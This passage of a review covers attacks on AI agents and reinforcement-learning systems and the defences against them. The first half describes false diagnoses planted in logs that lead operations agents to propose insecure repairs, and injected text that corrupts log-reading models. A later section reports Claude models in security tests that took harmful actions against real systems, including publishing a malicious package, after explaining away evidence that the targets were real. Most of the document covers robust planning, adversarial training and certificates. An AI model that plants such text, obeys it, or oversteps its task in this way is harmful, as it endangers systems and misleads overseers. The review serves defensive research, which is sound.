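4. The agent reads the text while investigating and adopts the repair as its own solution.
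5. Once a person or another agent carries out the repair, the attacker exploits the resulting weakness.

The repairs were to install software from an untrustworthy source, go back to a program version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking" because the planted text contains an easy way to finish the agent's task, not an instruction to abandon it. The name refers to the tendency of some AI systems to find shortcuts that score well without doing the job.

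They tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three repairs, five times each. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. It was 97% for a social network, 92% for an online shop and 82% for a hotel booking site. On the hotel site, the attacker could write only to traces that recorded web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. On the shop, only about 5.5% of the attacker's requests left planted text in the telemetry, but the attack still usually succeeded.

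Standard prompt injections, which openly tell the model to ignore its instructions, never worked in a comparison on the social network, and the agent identified slightly more than half of them as malicious. The researchers' breakdown of failed runs suggests that the agents recognised the new attack in only about four of the 180. Two commercial prompt injection detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed it every time, and a third from academic researchers missed it 85% of the time.

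Two features of the experiment made it easier for the attack to succeed. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had no true explanation to weigh against the planted one. The researchers also counted a run as a success once the agent proposed the repair, without testing whether a human engineer would approve it. However, the agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, which could make a false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 runs in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

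Even a much lower success rate would be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

### Hiding what outsiders can write

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. Before deployment, the defender sends their own system faulty requests with a harmless marker where an attacker would plant text, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it. A language model helps write templates that pick out these fields.

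While the system is running, ordinary software replaces the contents of each of these fields with a label such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. The original text stays in the logs for people to inspect.

None of the attacks succeeded against AIOpsShield. But the defence found the vulnerable fields with the same program the attack used to plant its text, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field the defence had missed. An attacker with a better search program might find one. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code. The researchers also acknowledge that some entries may have no structure for a template to match, and that the defence doesn't cover other routes, such as a malicious tool installed for the agent to use.

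Hiding the text did little harm to the agent's normal work. On 12 tasks involving genuine faults, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. The agent failed every run of five tasks with or without the defence, so those tasks could not show any harm. The defence could also hide the cause of a fault that depends on what a user typed, such as a program that crashes when a name contains an apostrophe.

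A security analyst has a harder problem, because an outsider's text is often the main evidence of an attack. An attempt to break into a database may consist of commands typed into a website's search box. If software replaces those commands with a label, the analyst can't recognise the attempt.

### Models that read logs for signs of attack

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested the language model GPT-4o mini on logs with planted text. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and put the text in the malicious ones. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The tests covered all 48 combinations of these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence.

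Direct commands to call the entry harmless never worked when the model was labelling entries, though they affected up to 15% of summaries. False claims of authority, written as if by the company's security staff, made an undefended model label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, corrupted 96% of an undefended model's summaries. Commands disguised as encoded data never worked, so they serve as a control, showing that the model rarely overlooked these attacks without effective planted text.

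Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down, and hardly any explicitly described the entry as harmless. A monitor that searched only for the word "harmless" would therefore miss nearly all of them.

The simplest defence marked each field and told the model to treat its contents as untrusted data. Of the other two, one added a filter for suspicious phrases and the other restricted the model's output to fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But this average includes the disguised commands, which never worked, and the direct commands, which rarely did. An attacker would choose the text that works best, so the table also gives the success rate of the most effective of the four kinds for each task.

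| Defence | Average over all attacks and tasks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

When the attacker knows which text works best, limiting the model to fixed answers is not clearly better than the phrase filter, and for labels both did worse than marking the fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two answers makes the model more likely to answer "benign", but their description of the defence allows three labels. Each test had 120 malicious entries, so differences of less than about 7 to 9 points may also be due to chance.

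Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o, so newer models may resist better, but old results are a poor basis for predictions. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier published findings, and it predicted that direct commands would work 92% of the time on an undefended model labelling entries, but the real rate was 0%. A newer model could differ just as much from the two studies' results. An agent that can act on a network also has more ways to do damage than one that only writes summaries.

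### Unfamiliar data or misplaced trust?

Planted text is a form of adversarial shift, which suggests training models on examples of it and flagging unusual entries. Such training probably explains why blunt commands now fail. But attackers change what they plant in response to the defence, as malware writers do. The detectors that missed the false diagnoses had already been trained against earlier prompt injections.

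Others see vulnerability to planted text as a design fault. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. They recommend using ordinary software to keep the two apart, rather than relying on the model's judgement. Marking the fields, a weak version of this, still left 75% of summaries open to the best attack. AIOpsShield's stronger version, which removes the text, stopped every attack in the test.

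Even with perfect separation, a model that never followed a command in a log could still be misled by a false diagnosis, because a diagnosis is a claim, not an instruction. Judging the claim requires knowing who could have written it. Suppose a message from the server's own software is nine times as likely to report a disk failure when the disk has failed as when it hasn't. The report then multiplies the odds of a failure by nine. An outsider can put the same words in a username field whatever the disk's condition, so there they barely change the odds. They are also strong evidence of an attack, because honest users don't report disk failures in their usernames.

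This is a reason to track the source of every field. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that investigates activity around a decoy, a storage area that no honest user has any reason to touch. Decoys are especially exposed to planted text because intruders can name files there as they like and expect a defender to read the names. The system separates what the cloud provider records itself, such as the account used, from what the visitor supplies, and groups events using only the provider's fields. In the design, software also shortens the visitor's text and marks it as data before the model sees it, but the prototype does not yet do this.

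The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers prompt injection, telemetry tampering and gradual changes in the input separately and proposes checks for each, but does not test them. For prompt injection, it recommends recording where each piece of text came from and when it last changed, and rejecting data of the wrong type, such as a sentence in a true-or-false field. A type check would catch little in the logs described here, because usernames and web addresses are already text.

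The evidence favours treating planted text mainly as a problem of separation and trust. Calling it a shift is also correct, but leads to defences that attackers can evade by rewording the text. Where the agent doesn't need an outsider's text, removing it is the best-supported option. Where the text is evidence, Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields behind any verdict that activity is harmless, and having a person review important decisions. A rule could then reject verdicts that cite only fields outsiders can write to, although the model might still cite a genuine field for a conclusion it drew from planted text.

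### A false statement from a trusted source

Tracking sources does not help if the trusted source is wrong. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests. They had been instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had accidentally left them connected. In the attacks on logs, an untrusted source supplies false observations, whereas in these tests the observations were true and the false information came from the prompt.

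In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cause closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised this view. The company said it had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

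In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each result from that run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It even treated the arrival of real security scanners as part of the exercise.

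The model's mistaken belief that its target was not real explains only part of this. When the researchers reran one key moment with stronger evidence of a real network, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. When a line in the results explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model did not publish the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

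The researchers also tried reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. If log-reading agents behave similarly, an agent warned at the start of a long investigation to distrust text in the logs may heed the warning less as it works. Pandey and Bhujang's tests could not have shown this, because their model handled each entry separately.

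These models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a simulation of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

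Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A company that uses a second model to check its network agent's repairs could have the same problem if the checker reads only the agent's explanation, since a planted diagnosis may mislead both models.

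## Training and testing systems against an attacker

Some of the defences described so far work against only one route of attack. Hiding outsiders' text helps an agent that reads logs, and working back to the true rewards helps a program that learned from false ones. More general methods prepare a system for any attack within a stated limit. These methods may reduce performance when the system is not under attack, or require more computing power or data, and they offer no guarantee if the attacker exceeds the limit.

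### Planning for the worst dynamics

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which a journal published in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve this problem. They were mainly worried about errors in estimating the probabilities. But Iyengar also describes it as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and then picks the probabilities that hurt it most. The value of a state satisfies

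$$V(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

which is the usual equation for the best policy with an added minimum. With suitable sets, solving it takes only slightly more computing than solving an ordinary MDP.

The set of probabilities a robust planner considers matters more than how it computes the plan. Suppose a company decides each day whether to keep a customer server online. A day online earns 1, a day offline earns 0, and a break-in costs 20. In 100 days online, intruders broke in twice. If the true probability of a break-in is 2% a day, staying online earns an average of $1 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.6$ a day. A robust planner prepares for the worst case in its set, so it takes the server offline if the set contains any probability above 5%, where staying online would lose money on average.

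If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, the server stays offline forever, which keeps it safe but makes it useless. Nilim and El Ghaoui instead build the set from data. One of their sets contains every distribution $p$ with $D_{KL}(f \,\|\, p) \le \beta$, where $f$ is the observed frequencies and $\beta$ depends on the confidence the planner wants. At 95% confidence, after two break-ins in 100 days, the set includes break-in probabilities up to about 6%, so the server still goes offline. After forty break-ins in 2,000 days, the set includes probabilities only up to about 2.7%, so the server stays online with a worst case of 0.46 a day.

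But that 0.46 covers only estimation errors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) also builds its set from past observations, so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. Neither method covers an intruder who finds a new flaw tomorrow and breaks in every day, costing the company 19 a day. Collecting more data makes this false confidence worse, because the set shrinks around what past intruders did. To plan for an attacker, the company has to base the set on what an attacker could do, and its logs are a poor guide to that.

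The shape of the set can also make a policy too cautious. In the earlier paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each probability its own range, because many probabilities can then take their worst values at once, even when the data make that combination very unlikely. The equation for $V(s)$ also relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit their later choices. Iyengar points out that this assumption is not always appropriate. For example, a rectangular set treats an intruder's single-use exploit as if it could work every day.

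### Training against a learned attacker

Solving a robust MDP exactly requires going through every state, which is impossible for an agent that sees camera images. Developers of such agents can use adversarial training instead. Zhang and colleagues proposed one version in 2021, in the same paper as the SA-RL attack, and called it alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

1. Hold the agent fixed and train an attacker to mislead it, as in SA-RL.
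2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the agent on the false observations that the attacker produces.
3. Repeat both steps.

The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo followed much the same pattern. The aim is again a max-min, with the minimum now over attack strategies $\nu$. The training doesn't guarantee that the agent can withstand other attacks, because it only prepares the agent for those the second network happens to find.

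An approach that needs less computation follows from the bound in the section on false observations, which shows that false readings do limited damage if they barely change the agent's action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' SA-PPO therefore adds to ordinary training a penalty that grows with the largest KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities for the true reading and for any allowed false one.

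Li and colleagues, whose results for ordinarily trained robots appeared earlier, also trained robots on the max-min objective, with SA-PPO's penalty, and with their own method, BAR-PPO. Each cell shows the average score without an attack, then the lowest average score under any of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Max-min training | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
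| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Max-min training made every robot perform much better under attack, but it lowered their normal scores by 32% to 72%. Ant lost only 4% of its score under the worst attack, mainly because its normal score was already so low. Judged by average score alone, max-min training beats ordinary training only if the worst attack happens in at least 44% of episodes for Ant and 74% for HalfCheetah. BAR-PPO beats ordinary training once the worst attack happens in about 6% of episodes for either robot. Few systems are under attack half of the time, though a company might still accept a lower average score to avoid a disaster.

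### Why training gets stuck

Li and colleagues argue that max-min training does badly because agents learn by making small changes to their policy that raise their score, and stop when no small change helps. The strongest attacker drastically lowers the scores of fragile policies but hardly affects robust ones. An agent with a mediocre robust policy therefore gets stuck if it can only reach an excellent one by passing through fragile policies. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended up stuck at a poor one.

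BAR-PPO uses a less damaging attacker, which picks the false reading that changes the agent's action probabilities most, whether or not the change reduces reward much. It also mixes in some ordinary training. Changing only the attacker raised normal scores by 75% to 156% compared with max-min training. Scores under the worst attack rose too, though by only 4% for Hopper. This is good evidence that the overly strong attacker caused much of the problem.

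Robustness still involves a tradeoff in some settings. Li and colleagues' theory does not cover the company network, where an intruder can make an infected computer look healthy. A defender that prepares for this has to isolate some computers that look healthy. Many of them will be healthy, and better training can't eliminate these unnecessary isolations.

An attack can also be so strong that the agent learns nothing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. If the attacker garbles every observation while the agent is on the bridge, the agent always falls off and never gets the reward that would teach it to cross, however long it trains. The same attack would do little harm on open ground. An attack of one fixed strength is therefore likely to be too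 strong in some parts of the task or too weak in others.

Their proposal, from January 2026, is to limit how much of the achievable reward an attack may destroy. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return available without an attack after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best return under the strongest allowed attack. An attack $\xi$ preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

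$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

where $Q^*_{\xi}$ is the best return for an agent that has adapted to the attack. If crossing the bridge is worth 100 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the attack must leave a way to earn at least 60.

The value of $\alpha$ also affects which risks the agent accepts. The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions has to gain more than 15 in the worst case. In a small grid where the attacker could alter the dynamics, a standard robust planner avoided the path to the goal, while a version with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal.

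These best returns are unknown for neural networks, so a separate network estimates the return at different attack strengths. The training software normally tries 40 strengths and finds the strongest that still preserves enough reward. It then picks a random strength, usually below that limit but occasionally above it.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with false observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly against attacks of that strength. Training at random strengths protected against a wider range, but the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ scored higher at every strength tested and without an attack. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one simulated robot with three training runs per setting, and the main comparison used the same kind of attack for training and testing. Attacks on the dynamics, where the bridge problem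 may be worst, remain untested beyond the small grid.

### Guarantees from added noise

Adversarial training does not show whether a better attacker would succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can do more than a certain amount of damage. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) obtains a certificate by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number the agent observes, both in training and in use.

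The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode. If $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, then

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

The attacker may spend the budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter most. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ when there is noise but no attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

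$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. For $p = 0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645. An attacker with $B = \sigma$ leaves a success rate of at least $\Phi(0.645) = 0.74$. With $B = 2\sigma$, the guarantee falls to $\Phi(-0.355) = 0.36$.

The proof works because noise hides small changes. If $B$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy observations with and without an attack have very similar distributions, so the agent's results can't differ much. Similar earlier certificates for classifiers assume that the attacker chooses the change before the noise appears, but in a longer task, an attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the noise and adjust the next change. Kumar and colleagues prove that adjusting in this way does not weaken the guarantee. In the worst case, the attacker does no better than one who uses the whole budget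 on a single number at the first step. They also construct a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so no better formula can hold for every task.

The developer has to choose the noise level with the attacker's budget in mind. Suppose doubling the noise lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.80. Against an attacker whose budget is twice the original $\sigma$, the guarantee improves from 0.36 to 0.44. Against an attacker whose budget equals the original $\sigma$, it falls from 0.74 to 0.63.

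In a one-round version of Pong and in CartPole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's score under attack. When smoothed agents were attacked, they scored much higher than the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues say this could mean that the guarantee is too pessimistic for these tasks or that the attack was weak.

The certificates do not extend to a full game of Pong. An attacker who can change every observation by $0.1\sigma$ has a total budget of $0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The guarantee falls from 0.74 after 100 steps to 0.36 after 400 and below 0.01 after 1,600.

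The problem is worse with images. The earlier attack on Pong changed each pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one brightness level out of 255. That is a change of size $84/255 \approx 0.33$ per image, or 3.3 over 100 images. To guarantee 0.74, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the agent would hardly see anything. This fits the earlier finding that smoothing helped much less against illusory attacks when their budget was larger.

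In the company network, suppressing one alert changes a 1 to a 0, so $B = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$, noise alone would push about 31% of readings past the midpoint between alert and no alert. Even without an attacker, the program would need many readings of the same computer to succeed 95% of the time.

### Guarantees against poisoned training data

Adding noise when an agent is deployed does not help if the agent learned from poisoned data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers certificates of robustness to such poisoning for agents that learn from recorded episodes without acting in the environment themselves. A fixed rule assigns each episode to one group based only on that episode's content. The developer trains one policy on each group, and the policies then vote on every action.

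Adding or removing an episode affects only one group, so $K$ changes can affect at most $K$ votes. Each vote that moves from the leading action to its rival narrows the lead by two, so the decision is safe if the lead is more than $2K$. For example, if 35 of 50 policies vote to isolate a computer and 15 vote to leave it alone, the lead is 20, and nine added episodes can't change the decision. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the same decision is safe against up to four replacements.

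A safe vote at one step is weak evidence that the whole task is safe, because one changed action can lead the system into a new situation. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower limit on the total reward. Their method lists the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path, and takes the lowest total. This requires an environment with a fixed start and no randomness, and a company network has neither.

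The votes are often closest at the moments that matter most. Counting votes over several recent steps can widen the winning action's lead if the right action usually stays the same from one step to the next. This helped in Freeway, but counting each step separately was often better in Breakout and a highway driving task, where the right action changes more often.

Using more groups generally let the agents tolerate more poison, but each policy then learns from less data, about 2% of the episodes with 50 groups. The certificate guarantees only that the poisoned agent will act as the clean one would have, even if the clean one would have been wrong. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on it if an attacker can change many episodes or the training algorithm itself. If each day of the company's logs is one episode, an intruder who stays for a month contributes about 30 episodes, far more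 than the nine in the example. Someone who controls the training simulator could poison every episode.

### Attackers who know the defence

Where no certificate is available, developers must rely on tests. As with malware detectors, success against old attacks doesn't reliably predict success against new ones, so a fair test needs an attacker who adapts to the system being tested.

Suppose an agent protects itself by averaging its last three readings. An attacker who ignores the averaging might push the readings up by 0.05, down by 0.05 and up again, which moves the average by only 0.017. An attacker who knows about the averaging pushes all three up and moves the average by the full 0.05. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* re-evaluated published defences for language models using attacks adapted to each defence, and most failed.

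Comparing defences is also difficult because research groups use different tasks, attacks and budgets. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark, applies the same tests to 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The agents learned to land a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) or drive on a highway, using the common algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC. The tests covered five attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each.

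The table shows results under an attack that takes ten small steps in the most harmful direction. Scores are averaged over the attack sizes, and a score of 1 means the agent did as well as it did with no attack and no defence. Feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, and outlier clipping limits unusual readings. The detector replaces suspicious readings with the last one that looked normal.

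| Task and agent | No defence | Averaging three readings | Added noise | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

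Several defences did more harm than the attack. The detector performed very badly in LunarLander, probably because a falling spacecraft's readings change quickly, and an agent that steers by an old reading crashes. Averaging was the best defence for the SAC agent in LunarLander, but it nearly halved SAC's score on the highway, where the attack had done no damage. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes averaging as consistently strong. A company should therefore measure how much a defence lowers performance without an attack before deciding whether it needs the defence.

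A perfect score can mislead too. The PPO agent on the highway scored exactly 1.00 under every attack and with every defence, possibly because it drives nearly the same way whatever it observes, like the coin-tossing agent that no false reading could affect. In LunarLander, the PPO agent often scored above 1 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to its poor normal performance.

None of these attacks was adaptive, because they used the agent's policy to calculate the false reading, but not the defence that would process it. The 0.75 for averaging may therefore be too high, since averaging would cancel less of an attack that kept pushing in one direction. Developers could use the same library for a harder test by attacking the defence and the policy as one system.
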